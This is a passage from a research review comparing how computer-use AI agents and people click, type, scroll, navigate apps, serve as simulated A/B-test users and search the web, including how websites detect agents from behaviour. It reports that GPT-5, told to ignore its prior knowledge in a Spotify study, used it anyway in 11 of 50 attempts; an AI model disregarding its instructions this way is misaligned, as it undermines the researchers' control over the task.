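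Progress in drawing is harder to judge. CUActSpot includes drawing, but its best result comes from GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced. OSWorld-Pro doesn't score drawing separately, and Lu and colleagues' tasks don't include it. In the December office study, the newest models still had trouble following a drawn line by eye, which tracing an outline also requires.

### When the target moves

Li and Shi's experiments showed that agents miss events between screenshots. An agent can also identify the right target and the right place to click, but still miss because the target moves before the click.

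Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, isolated this problem by running the same tasks in three conditions. In Paused, the screen stays the same while the model thinks. In Live, it keeps changing. In Replay, the agent receives the same changing images as in Live, but an answer that was right for the first image still counts. If an agent succeeds in Replay but fails in Live, it failed because its answer had gone out of date, not because the changing images confused it.

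One task was to click a balloon drifting at 8 pixels per second, slow enough to take four minutes to cross a 1920-pixel-wide screen. A person could easily follow it by eye and click it. The open model Qwen3.8-27B hit it every time in Paused and Replay but never in Live. In one Live trial, the click landed 84 pixels from the balloon.

Chen and Wang then added software that, just before the click, found the balloon in the newest screenshot and replaced the model's coordinates with the balloon's current position. At speeds from 4 to 16 pixels per second, this raised success from 0% to 100%, although the model took just as long to answer. Running the model again on a newer screenshot could lower success. At 2 pixels per second, the original click hit the balloon every time, but a second run added so much delay that every attempt missed.

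New coordinates don't help when the opportunity has gone or the right action has changed. In another task, a notification disappeared after 4 seconds, but the model needed 5.3 seconds to respond. In a third, a trading signal reversed while the model was thinking, so the agent needed to decide again.

These results explain how timing failures happen, but not how often they occur in the leading agents. The models were fairly small and ran on a single graphics processor, and the researchers wrote the coordinate updates specifically for each task. Still, the updates show that better software around the model can fix some timing failures without a faster model.

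More frequent observation can hurt performance. In browser games, Li and Shi's observation software made results worse because the extra work slowed the agent's reactions. The additional images also lowered Gemini 3 Flash's overall success rate by 12 percentage points, apparently because they made it worse at choosing where to act.

An agent has to decide how much to watch, as people constantly do when they skim a video or wait for a page to finish loading. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Living-Screen-Native GUI Agents on Short-Video Platforms*, using tasks in which the video kept playing while the agent worked. None of the leading models they tested matched people in both accuracy and efficiency, and the most common fault was watching too much or too little.

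## Mouse movement, typing and scrolling

An agent rarely uses the mouse and keyboard the way a person does, even when it clicks the right button in time. A website can record the difference because the browser sends the page separate events for pointer movements, key presses and scrolling.

### How people point

A person reaching for a button usually makes one fast movement towards it, then slower ones to correct the aim. In *Short-time, Wavelet-inspired Mouse Submovement Detection*, Ham and Boudaoud (2026) call these submovements and link them to the hand's larger error at higher speeds, which makes it efficient to cover most of the distance quickly and then correct. Submovements often overlap, so the pointer can follow a smooth, slightly curved path without visibly stopping. Fewer than 1% of about 6,500 recordings of 13 people aiming in a shooting game contained seven or more submovements.

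People correct their aim intermittently rather than at every instant. *Intermittent control as a model of mouse movements* (Álvarez Martín, Gollee and colleagues, 2021) fits recorded movements with a model in which a person predicts where the pointer will go and corrects it only when it strays too far from the prediction. This model reproduced the variability of real movements better than earlier models with continuous correction. A person can make several such corrections during one reach, whereas an agent has to wait for its next screenshot.

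How long the reach takes depends on the target's distance and size. The psychologist Paul Fitts measured this in 1954 by having 16 people tap back and forth between two plates with a stylus. Fitts's law, in the form now common in research on computer interfaces, is

MT = a + b log₂(D/W + 1)

MT is the movement time, D the distance to the target and W the target's width. The logarithm is the movement's difficulty in bits. Researchers find a (in seconds) and b (in seconds per bit) by fitting the equation to measurements of particular people using a particular device.

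Suppose the "Change booking" button is 100 pixels wide and 700 pixels from the pointer. The difficulty is

log₂(700/100 + 1) = log₂(8) = 3 bits

If a were 0.1 seconds and b were 0.15 seconds per bit, the movement would take 0.1 + 0.15 × 3 = 0.55 seconds. Putting the button 1,500 pixels away would raise the difficulty to 4 bits and add 0.15 seconds. Shrinking the button to about 47 pixels at the original distance would have the same effect.

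*Fitts' Law* (MacKenzie, 2018) reproduces Fitts's data, in which average times ranged from 180 milliseconds for the easiest taps to 731 for the hardest. The law applies to people who move as fast as they can and miss about 4% of the time. It predicts only how long the movement takes, not its path.

### Why an agent's click has no path

An agent whose click action specifies only an end point takes about as long to click a target 1,500 pixels away as one 15 pixels away, because nearly all the time goes on capturing the screen and running the model. Fitts's law therefore doesn't describe this agent. Small targets are still harder for it, but it misses them more often instead of moving more slowly. If the pointer passes through intermediate points, either the model output separate moves or the harness added them.

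The seven agents whose pointers jumped in Wang and colleagues' study were OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 attempts, divided among the flight, shop and forum tasks. At every click, the site received one pointer movement, already at the target, followed immediately by a button press and release. The 56 students' pointers left paths whose curvature and direction the researchers could measure.

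### Typing and scrolling

Human typing speed varies from person to person and with the letters being typed. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018), 168,960 volunteers each copied 15 sentences. They pressed a key every 239 milliseconds on average, but the fastest tenth averaged 122 and the slowest tenth 481. Typing the same letter twice, as in "ll", took 176 milliseconds on average, compared with 215 for pairs such as "er" that people usually type with the left hand. About 6% of key presses were Backspace or Delete, and 25% came before the typist had released the previous key. The volunteers came from a typing-test website and most had taken a typing course, so they may be faster than most people.

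None of the agents in Wang and colleagues' study typed like this. Atlas, ChatGPT Agent and Comet pasted their text. The table covers the students and the four agents that sometimes typed, with times in milliseconds.

| Who typed | Average gap between keys | Standard deviation of the gap | Average time a key stayed down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 120.4 | 78.7 | 97.5 |
| Skyvern | 9.5 | 0.8 | 11.3 |
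| Browser Use | 5.3 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| Manus | 1.4 | 0.2 | 52.9 |
| Claude for Chrome | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The students' gap appears to run from releasing one key to pressing the next, while Dhakal and colleagues measured from one press to the next. Adding the time a key stayed down brings the students' gap to about 218 milliseconds, close to the volunteers' 239.

For the two open-source agents, Wang and colleagues traced the typing rhythm to the harness. Skyvern's code inserts all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once, then types the rest with 10-millisecond gaps. Browser Use's code leaves 18 milliseconds between keystrokes and holds each key for 1 millisecond. The site recorded different values, probably because the browser processed the queued events in bursts. These typing settings are hard-coded, so training the model on human keystrokes would not change them.

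When the harness offers more than one way to enter text, the method used depends partly on the model. Claude normally set a field's value directly, without keystrokes. When agents were told in the forum task to type their reply and not paste it, only Claude switched to keystrokes.

Manus and Skyvern used deletion keys at rates comparable to the students', for 7% and 2% of their keystrokes, but in different ways. Manus pressed delete before filling a field, perhaps to clear it. Skyvern repeatedly typed a text, deleted all of it and typed an equivalent one. The students were more likely fixing typing mistakes or rewording.

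The agents also scrolled in jumps, while most students scrolled for longer and less regularly. Skyvern and Manus often jumped straight to the same positions on every attempt, which suggests that they found the target in the page's structure. Atlas, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent scrolled in shorter bursts, and may have needed a new screenshot each time to see what had come into view. Browser Use did both. ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer than the students on average, so heavy scrolling alone is not a sign of a person.

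### A study that did record pointer movement

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that agents' pointers jump. Six agents and 30 people went through seven test pages. On the pages with a short form, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT each moved the pointer more than 150 pixels. Skyvern and AutoGen, which act on page elements through Playwright, moved it less.

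The two groups measured different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues looked for a run of pointer positions between clicks, while Kang and colleagues calculated the total distance the pointer covered. Suppose a pointer jumps from a text field to a button 300 pixels to the right and 400 pixels lower. The distance is

√(300² + 400²) = 500 pixels

The pointer jumped 500 pixels without passing through any point in between. A total distance of 150 pixels could therefore also come from jumps, and doesn't show that the path was continuous or curved.

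The studies also tested different products. Wang and colleagues tested Claude as a browser extension, and Kang and colleagues tested it through Anthropic's computer use tool. The effect is clearest in typing, because both groups logged key presses. The extension filled forms without keystrokes by default, but in Kang and colleagues' later study, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT typed one character at a time, with about 40 to 70 key presses. Some of the newer products may also move the pointer through intermediate points, but this can't be determined from the total distance it travels.

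The lack of a mouse path can affect whether an agent completes a task. On one of Kang and colleagues' pages, a button appeared only while the pointer was over its panel. A person could reveal it by accident while moving the mouse across the page, but among the agents, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. Both read the page's structure, so they may have found the button there before it became visible.

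### People and an agent with the same keyboard

Comparisons of mouse use don't separate an agent's choices from the limits of its tools. *Beyond Task Completion* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) largely avoided this problem by giving people and an agent the same keys and no mouse. Six experienced terminal users and an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 84 tasks in 15 terminal programs, which draw their menus and lists as text. The people completed 76.4% on their first attempts, and the agent completed 82.9% of its runs.

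Navigation keys, such as the arrows, made up 42.4% of the people's input and 14.2% of the agent's. Deletion keys made up 8.2% of the people's input and 0.9% of the agent's. The agent mostly pressed letters, digits and symbols, which accounted for 73.6% of its input and 42.6% of the people's. To open a file in a long list, for example, a person might press the down arrow until the right name is highlighted, while an agent might type the name into a search box.

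The researchers sorted keys by type rather than purpose, so the real gap in navigation may be smaller. For example, some terminal programs use the letter j to move down a list, and each such press would count as a letter.

Despite the different mix of keys, the agent's key sequences were about as similar to a person's as two people's were to each other. One of the four measures was

similarity = 1 − d/L

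Here d is the smallest number of key insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, and L is the length of the longer sequence. Turning "down, down, Enter" into "down, Enter" takes one deletion, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 67 on a scale of 0 to 100. On this measure, pairs of people scored 28.6, and pairs of a person and the agent scored 34.1. Another measure used the longest shared sequence after the keys were grouped into four types and repeats were merged. On that one, pairs of people scored 62.7, and pairs of a person and the agent scored 60.1. Hu and colleagues found no reliable difference on any of the four measures.

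These results are consistent because the people differed so much from one another. A score of 28.6 between two people is easy for an agent to match, and a study with only six participants could have missed a modest difference. Repeated runs of the agent were much more alike, scoring between 74 and 86 across the four measures.

The agent used the navigation keys less than people did, even though it had the same keys available. But it received a new screen only after each turn, so moving down a list and checking its position was slower than it is for a person watching the highlight move. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from this delay and how much came from habits the model learned in training.

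### How websites tell agents from people

Website operators want to identify automated visitors because these can copy content in bulk, try stolen passwords or buy up tickets for resale. Even harmless ones use server capacity and distort visitor statistics, and some publishers want to charge them. Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, reported that AI bots accounted for 8.7% of requests for web pages in 2025. Browsing agents are harder to recognise than older bots because many run in an ordinary browser on the user's own computer, so their network address and browser type can match a person's.

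Wang and colleagues tested whether a classifier could use behaviour to tell people from agents and name the particular agent. They described each visit with 50 features of mouse use, typing and scrolling, trained the classifier on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest. They measured its performance with F1, which combines how often its identifications were right with how many of each kind of visitor it found. A perfect score is 1. The classifier scored 0.9994 using behaviour alone, while one using 418 features of the browser and computer, such as screen size and fonts, scored 0.82. Pasting, the range of angles in the pointer's path and how long keys stayed down were among the most useful behavioural features.

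The classifier's score was near-perfect only on tasks it had trained on. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, F1 fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for the shop and 0.63 for flight booking. Part of that fall may come from mistaking one agent for another rather than for a person. Adding the browser features raised the scores to between 0.93 and 0.97, but these scores probably overstate how well the method would work elsewhere. The students used their own computers, while the agents ran on the researchers' machines or company servers, so the classifier could have partly learned to recognise the computers.

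Kang and colleagues reached 100% accuracy with behavioural features, but their result has a similar weakness. They had only 30 runs per agent, and they trained and tested the classifier on the same seven pages.

Wang and colleagues also turned on both AI-blocking settings in Cloudflare's free service. The settings stopped only Manus, while the researchers' own classifier detected all seven agents. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised its declared identity rather than its behaviour. For Claude and Comet, Cloudflare blocked some requests from the companies' servers, but the agents on the local computers still finished.

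The comparison favored the classifier, which the researchers had trained on these seven agents and this website. They also did not test Cloudflare's paid products. The result shows that a site relying on the free settings would have missed most of these agents, but not that the classifier would beat a commercial detector on other sites.

A site can also mistake a person for an agent and wrongly turn them away. Someone with a password manager may fill in a form without typing, and someone who navigates by keyboard may leave no pointer path. A sample of 56 undergraduates doing three tasks can't represent everyone this might happen to.

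Agents could instead declare themselves. Many sites publish a robots.txt file that lists which pages automated visitors may fetch, but a visitor can ignore the file or give a false name. Web Bot Auth makes a false name harder to use. The agent's operator signs part of a request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature identifies the operator, but a visitor without one may still be an agent.

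Signing is also voluntary. According to Wang and colleagues, Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern did not sign their requests as of April 2026, and operators that did could choose which ones to sign. To recognise the remaining agents, a site still has to look for clues such as pasted text and jumping pointers, which the researchers expect to become less reliable as agents change.

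## Finding a way through an application

Two people can click and type in much the same way but take different routes through an application. One uses the search box, while the other opens a promising page and follows its links. An agent's route matters to companies that test new designs with agents instead of people.

### Ten search tasks in Spotify

In *Same Outcomes, Different Journeys*, Movin, Hauff and colleagues (2026) compared 39 people with one agent in the Spotify music app. Each of the ten tasks ended with playing a suitable song, and finding it took several steps. One task was to play the first track of the newest album by the composer of a Netflix series about chess. This meant identifying the series, finding its soundtrack, opening the composer's page and picking the newest album.

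The people used their own phones and accounts. Each received four tasks and could skip any task after ten minutes. No one received a task if they had said they already knew the answer. The agent was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, operating a simulated Android phone through a harness called AppAgent. It attempted every task under five test accounts, with up to 50 actions per attempt.

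GPT-5 could answer seven of the ten tasks from memory, so the researchers instructed it to act as if it knew nothing about music or films and to find everything in Spotify. In 11 of the 50 attempts it used its knowledge anyway. For example, one task described a podcast only as a New York Times podcast about pop music, and in one attempt the agent immediately searched for its name, "popcast". The researchers removed these 11 attempts, nine of which had succeeded, and analysed the other 39.

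| | Agent | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed | 22 of 39 (56.4%) | 80 of 150 (53.3%) |
| Median number of actions | 11 | 18 |
| Average time | 1,076 seconds | 209 seconds |

The similar success rates are weaker evidence of similar ability than they seem, because the study could have missed a fairly large difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 71% for the agent and from 45% to 61% for the people. The agent also had more time, with an average attempt lasting almost 18 minutes, well past the point at which people could skip a task. Movin and colleagues attribute most of this slowness to the model's response time and the simulated phone, neither of which they tried to speed up.

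The agent's search queries were worded much like people's. The researchers compared the first query of each attempt, character by character, on a scale where identical queries score 1. On average, a query from the agent and one from a person scored 0.58, and queries from two people scored 0.57. Queries from two of the agent's attempts scored 0.75, so the agent repeated itself more than people repeated one another. Hu and colleagues found the same in terminal programs.

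The chess task produced the least similar queries, with a similarity of 0.28. The agent typed general terms such as "chess netflix", while some people remembered the series and typed "queen's gambit". Unlike the people, the agent had instructions not to use what it already knew. That rule kept it from skipping the app, but on this task it also made its searches less like a person's.

Across eight of the tasks, the agent used 40 different queries. Judged by shared words, these were similar to 46% of all the searches people made. Forty queries picked at random from the people's own were similar to 37%, and their 40 most common queries were similar to 58%. A designer who needed realistic search terms for a test could therefore get fairly good ones from this agent.

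### Returning to search or following links

The agent and the people differed more in their routes through the app than in the words they used. Movin and colleagues sorted Spotify's screens into types, such as search, artist and playlist, and counted how often each type led to another. The agent followed a search with another search 48% of the time. The next table shows where the agent and the people went from two other screens.

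| Starting screen | Agent | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A podcast's main page | Search, 76% | An episode, 67%; search, 27% |
| A playlist | An artist, 83% | The player, 50%; an artist, 32%; search, 11% |

From a podcast's page, the people usually opened an episode, while the agent usually went back and searched again. The people's moves were also more varied.

To measure how much the routes had in common, the researchers listed the ten most frequent moves for the agent and for the people. A move here is a step from one type of screen to another, such as from search to an artist. They divided the number of moves on both lists by the number of different moves on the two lists together. The lists shared seven moves, so

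overlap = 7 / (10 + 10 − 7) = 7/13 = 0.54

An overlap of 1 would mean identical lists. The overlap, calculated for each task and then averaged, was 0.44 for the top ten moves and 0.29 for the top twenty, or about nine matching moves out of twenty. Movin and colleagues conclude that the agent and the people shared the busiest routes, such as from search to an artist and on to an album, but differed on the less common ones.

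The overlap figures are hard to interpret because the study gives no comparable figure for two groups of people. Each task also had 12 to 18 attempts by people but at most five by the agent. With so few attempts, a move the agent made only once could reach its top twenty, so chance may explain part of the low score of 0.29.

The agent's frequent returns to search are a clearer pattern, but we don't know what caused them. The prompt told the model to "first search for that song in the app" to learn who wrote a song, and the people received no such advice. Most of the people had also used Spotify for more than ten years, so their own accounts probably offered more familiar things to browse than the agent's test accounts. The model may have learned in training to prefer search, but this study can't separate that from the effects of the prompt and the accounts.

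The study covers one app and one agent, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, and most lived in Sweden. Another model might browse more, and people might search more in an app they didn't know.

### From keystrokes to goals

*A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people as they each attempted 60 everyday Windows tasks, such as making a chart in Excel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the same tasks with a mouse and keyboard. The sighted people completed 99.2% of the tasks, and Claude completed 78.3%.

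The sighted people's routes varied widely. To find a 10-inch frying pan on Walmart's website and add it to the cart, one person mostly typed and finished in 35 seconds with 40 actions, while another mostly scrolled and clicked, taking 94 seconds and 291 actions. Two people moved a file between folders by dragging it, while a third used menus and finished about five seconds sooner.

Claude typed more than the sighted people and used the mouse less. It often typed out long web addresses where people would copy and paste them. It used no keyboard shortcuts and almost never dragged anything, though it could have done both.

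Counting clicks and key presses can make two traces look more different than they are. Pressing Ctrl+S and clicking the Save button, for example, are different inputs with the same effect. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces MAP (Multi-level Action Parsing), which describes each trace at four levels. The table uses the example of someone putting a cat video into a slide presentation.

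| Level | What it describes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | The mouse or keyboard input | Pressing Ctrl+V |
| Functions and consequences | What the input did and what changed | A command that pastes the video onto the slide |
| Methods | The procedure that the action belongs to | Adding the video to the presentation, after opening the folder, copying the video and opening the presentation |
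| Goals | The result that those procedures serve | A presentation with the video in it |

Fixed rules assign the operations and functions. Claude Sonnet 5 assigns the remaining labels, choosing each method from a list of 13 that includes open, edit, search and verify. In a sample of traces that the researchers labelled by hand, the model chose the same method as they did for 79.5% of actions on average. Most disagreements were about where one method ended and the next began.

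MAP compares traces in three ways. The *pattern* score counts how often each label and each short run of labels occurs. Suppose one trace has three clicks and one key press, and another has one click and three key presses. Counting single actions only, their similarity is

(3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√(3² + 1²) × √(1² + 3²)) = 6/10

or 60 on a scale of 0 to 100. The full score also includes runs of two and three actions and gives the longer runs more weight. The *sequence* score lines up two traces and measures how many positions match. The *effort* score compares how many actions and how much time went on each label.

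The researchers applied these measures to 30 of the 60 tasks. In the table, "people" is the average similarity between two sighted people, and "agent" is the average similarity between Claude and a sighted person.

| Level | Pattern: people | Pattern: agent | Sequence: people | Sequence: agent | Effort: people | Effort: agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | 86.2 | 42.8 | 52.9 | 34.7 | 72.8 | 25.6 |
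| Methods | 76.8 | 73.5 | 72.0 | 68.9 | 78.1 | 68.5 |
| Goals | 77.5 | 77.5 | 72.2 | 74.4 | 64.8 | 62.2 |

For clicks and key presses, Claude's pattern score was about half the score between two people. For methods, the gap shrank to about three points. For example, a person and Claude might both open a file, edit it and export it, but with different inputs. The effort scores for methods still differed by almost ten points because Claude divided its actions and time among the methods differently.

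The researchers also trained a classifier to identify which of the 16 people or two agents had produced a trace. It correctly identified 83.3% of the agents' traces from functions and consequences, but only 20.0% from methods. The signatures that websites can find in pointer movements and typing are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent's overall procedure is unusual.

The close match in methods is less impressive because the instructions often specified which methods to use. The Excel task told participants to open a named file, create a bar chart with particular axes and change its title. Anyone who followed those instructions would produce a similar list of methods.

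An agent can have a high pattern score and still fail most tasks. A second version of the agent, which could use only the keyboard, scored 72.2 for methods when compared with sighted people, almost as high as the ordinary agent's 73.5, but it completed only 41.7% of the full set of tasks.

### Seeking help, closing windows and checking

MAP separates the main purpose of a task from the extra goals people take on along the way. In 96.7% of its traces, the ordinary agent's final goal was the one people most often ended with. This figure does not measure whether the agent achieved that goal.

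The agents often left out the extra goals. Nine of the 22 goals the researchers observed among blind users involved seeking help, for example from online resources or a screen reader's assistant. Eight of the 20 they observed among sighted users involved checking something or managing windows. The agents seldom looked for help or closed windows and tabs they no longer needed.

These omissions may not affect whether the agent completes the task. A spreadsheet is equally correct with or without spare windows open behind it. But when a person stops to look up an instruction, the designer can see that something is unclear. In the original recordings, one sighted person looked under "Layout" for the control that changes a PowerPoint slide's orientation. It was in the "Slide Size" submenu under "Design", and the person never found it. A designer would learn more from that failed search than from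 an agent that went straight to the control.

MAP's count of distinct goals exaggerates the difference between people and agents. MAP reports 86 for the sighted people and 45 for the ordinary agent, but there were eight people and only one agent, and eight people are likely to think of more things to do. The absence of particular goals, such as seeking help, is better evidence than the totals.

MAP also found that the ordinary agent used the "verify" method more often than sighted people did. This method covers actions that examine something without changing it, such as opening a shopping cart to see whether a product is there. People can check a page just by looking at it, which leaves no action in the log, so the finding doesn't mean the agent checked its work better. In the original tests, Claude sometimes completed every step except the last, which was clicking "Save" or "Apply".

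### Agents in place of test users

Companies usually compare two designs with an A/B test. They randomly show each visitor either the current page or a new version, and measure which group clicks or buys more. Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent A/B*, interviewed six people who ran such tests. The interviewees said a project typically took from three months to more than a year, and teams competed for visitors to test on. Simulated visitors could try a design before a company spent that time or exposed customers to a bad page.

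Researchers can use agents to look for problems before a study with people begins. *UXAgent* (2025) describes a system that generates thousands of personas (profiles of invented users) and gives them to agents that try out a website. A researcher can replay each session and question the agent about it. Five specialists in user research praised the system's originality but had concerns about the future use of agents in such studies.

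An earlier paper on the same system, also called *UXAgent* (2025), explains that the agent reads a simplified version of the page's code. The agent could therefore miss a problem that is visible only on the screen, such as a button that blends into the background.

Simulated users can find faults without behaving like the average person. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports that an agent may use the search box in one run and a menu in the next, so repeated runs reveal more of a site's problems. But an agent that keeps returning to search, like the one in Spotify, will rarely reach the pages people find by browsing. Some sites block simulated users, so a company may need to grant them access to its own site.

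Predicting the winner of an A/B test is harder, because the agents have to react to the change as people would. Lu and colleagues tested a shorter list of product filters on Amazon, with 500 agents using the existing design and 500 using the new one, while Amazon tested the same feature with about two million people. The agents bought slightly more with the new design, and the difference in the human test was in the same direction.

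The agents' sessions looked quite different from the customers', as these averages for the existing design show.

| Per session | Customers | Agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches | 6.40 | 1.42 |
| Products opened | 6.96 | 1.87 |
| Filter options clicked | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Purchases | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| All actions | 15.96 | 6.05 |

In this study people searched more than the agents did, whereas in Spotify the agents searched more. The agents had a stated shopping goal and went directly towards it, while many customers may have been comparing products or just looking around. An agent's preference for search therefore depends on the task and the site. In both studies the agents took fewer actions and explored less than people.

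The agents used the filters, which were the feature under test, about 75% more often than customers did, despite taking far fewer actions overall. A change to the filters could easily affect agents more than it affects people.

The evidence that the agents detected any difference is also weak. Lu and colleagues report 403 purchases by the 500 agents with the old design and 414 by the 500 with the new one. They call the increase statistically significant, with a chi-square value of 5.51. Recalculating it from those counts gives

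χ² = (0.828 − 0.806)² / (0.817 × 0.183 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.81

Here 0.817 is the share of all 1,000 agents that bought something, and 0.183 is the share that didn't. A value of 0.81 means two equally good designs would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. With only one pair of designs, the agents had an even chance of matching the human result by guessing. Lu and colleagues recommend their system as a complement to tests with people, not a replacement, and these figures don't support a stronger recommendation.

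*SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026) used more shops and better-informed personas. The researchers work at Shopify, which provides software for online shops, and built each shop's simulated buyers from records of its real visitors. For 20 shops that had changed their design, they compared how often agents and people added products to the cart before and after the change. The simulation took less than an hour, while a live test takes weeks.

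Castelo and colleagues conclude that agents can reliably predict A/B test results. With 50 agents, the simulated changes agreed in direction in about 51% of shops, and with 700 agents they agreed in 73%. But they describe this analysis as a comparison of two runs of the same simulation, so the 73% may measure how consistent the agents were with each other rather than with shoppers. They also chose shops where the human response had clearly changed. Because the agents read the accessibility tree, the researchers left out mainly visual changes, which often make up a redesign.

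Two studies by Amazon researchers tested a simpler kind of simulation, in which the model judges a design without browsing the site. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026) gave the model personas based on real shoppers' behaviour and showed it pictures of the designs from 40 past tests. The model picked the better design in 75% of the tests that measured clicks and 80% of those that measured subscriptions when it rated both designs together, but in only 40% and 45% when it rated each design separately.

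This is a serious weakness for a simulation of shoppers, because a real visitor to an A/B test sees only one version. The successful format is closer to asking an expert which of two designs will do better, which could still help a company choose what to test. But the researchers excluded tests with unclear results and picked the best question format using the same 40 tests, so the scores are probably higher than a company would get on new designs.

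Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, simulated 67 past marketing tests, including the inconclusive ones, with 1,000 agents each. Every agent had the profile of a real customer from that test. The agents correctly predicted the direction of the result in 70% of cases.

Hut and Masoero do not treat this as clear evidence that the agents had predicted anything. Always guessing that the new version would do better would have been right 57% of the time, and the agents leaned towards that answer too. The real tests were also noisy, and the researchers estimate that repeating one would give the same direction only 69% of the time. When they sorted the results into "launch", "harmful" and "inconclusive", the agents matched the real category in 41% of tests, compared with 33% for random guessing.

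The agents also predicted effects much larger than the real ones. A shopper may barely notice a new banner, but a model that is given a description of it and must choose whether to click will attend to it closely. Hut and Masoero reduced this error by comparing the agents' predictions with customers' behaviour before each test and correcting for the difference. In 16 tests, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77. The correction fixed the size of the predicted effects, but the researchers did not show that it made their direction more accurate. They suggest that training models on records of real choices might work better.

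These results support using agents to find faults more than using them to choose between designs. A developer can check a fault by opening the form where an agent got stuck, but if agents prefer one page by two percentage points, only a test with people can show whether customers agree. Movin and colleagues add that a company that tuned its search system on agents' traces could end up designing for habits its users don't have. Spotify, for example, might improve repeated searches while neglecting the links between playlists, artists and episodes.

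The risk is greater for people whose habits differ most from an agent's. Hut and Masoero warn that simulated tests could screen out designs that would help occasional customers or groups the model represents poorly. The keyboard-only agent in the Windows tests shows how this could happen. It was told to assist a blind user, and a screen reader was running, but the agent received pictures of the screen and couldn't use the speech. Its mix of key presses and shortcuts looked much like a blind person's, with a pattern score of 88.7 compared with 93.8 between two blind people. Yet blind participants silenced the speech about three times in every 100 actions, and the agent almost never did. It completed 41.7% of the tasks, while the blind and low-vision participants completed about 85%. A designer who relied on this agent could blame the interface for the agent's failures and miss the barriers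 that blind people face. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues suggest using simulation only for early design work when disabled people can't take part directly.

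## Searching the web thoroughly

A person looking for a song in Spotify can play it and hear whether it is the right one. A person researching a question on the open web has no similar check, because an answer based on three pages can look as complete as one based on thirty.

A thorough search does well on four measures: how many of the relevant sources the searcher finds, how good those sources are, whether the searcher checks the answer's claims against them, and when the searcher stops. A search can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, someone choosing a hotel might open twenty pages and still copy last year's price from one of them.

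### When to leave a source

*Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (Pirolli and Card, 1995) uses a theory from biology to explain how people look for information. People weigh the value of information against the effort of finding it, much as animals weigh food against the effort of getting it. *Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) develops this into models of how long people stay with one cluster of information, how they judge a page from cues such as a link's wording, and which items they pursue.

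The rule for leaving a cluster, or "patch", comes from the biologist Eric Charnov's 1976 work. As Eliassen (2009) states it, a forager should leave when its intake rate in the patch drops to the habitat's average.

Suppose someone is collecting facts about a hotel from review sites. Each site yields 6 new facts in the first minute, 4 in the second, 2 in the third and 1 in the fourth, and finding and opening the next site takes 2 minutes.

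| Minutes on each site | Facts from each site | Minutes including the move | Facts per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 13 | 6 | 2.2 |

The person does best by leaving after two minutes. A third minute would bring only 2 facts, less than the 2.5 per minute they would average by moving on. If the move took 6 minutes, staying for three minutes would be best, at 12/9 = 1.33 facts per minute. The person therefore does better to stay longer with a source when the next one takes longer to reach.

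Real searchers don't know these numbers in advance, and Eliassen asks how a forager could ever know the average. People seem to use rough cues, such as how long ago they last found something. The rule also assumes that all facts are equally useful, but a shopper furnishing a room still needs a wardrobe even if sofas are quicker to find.

Moving to a new source takes a different amount of effort for an agent than for a person. If the agent sends queries straight to a search engine and fetches several pages at once, moving on takes little effort, and the theory favours sampling many sources briefly. It takes much more if the agent has to click through pages and wait for a new screenshot each time. The basic control loop doesn't measure how much useful information the search is yielding, so the model has to judge when to stop.

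### Where an agent loses evidence

A person can keep a dozen tabs open and go back to any of them. Many AI research systems instead work through text, and they can lose evidence at every step. The model writes a query, and a search engine returns a list of titles, links and short extracts. The harness fetches some of the pages and converts them to text. The model reads this text within its limited context, then writes a summary.

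A poor query can miss the best pages. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six web agents and found that OpenAI's Operator made good use of websites' filters, while the other five relied too much on broad keyword searches. When an agent is looking for a hotel room under €100, a price filter removes every room that costs more, but a keyword search may return any page that mentions the price.

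Search results leave out anything the search engine hasn't indexed. A hotel's site, for example, may show available rooms only after a visitor enters a date. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), which introduced a test of AI research systems, reports that systems without live browsing often gave outdated or invented information in such cases.

Fetching a page can also lose some of its content. *Mind2Web 2* audited its own grading software and found four cases in which the evidence for a claim was in a collapsed section that the software had not opened. A person would click to expand the section, but an agent that fetched pages the same way would miss the evidence.

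An agent may find the right page and still give a wrong answer. In a search for a fellowship, Operator opened the correct page but cited a web address that differed from the real one by a few words. The researchers suggest that the model had trouble grounding its answer in a long context. Other systems found the right product page but reported the wrong price.

### One fact that is hard to find

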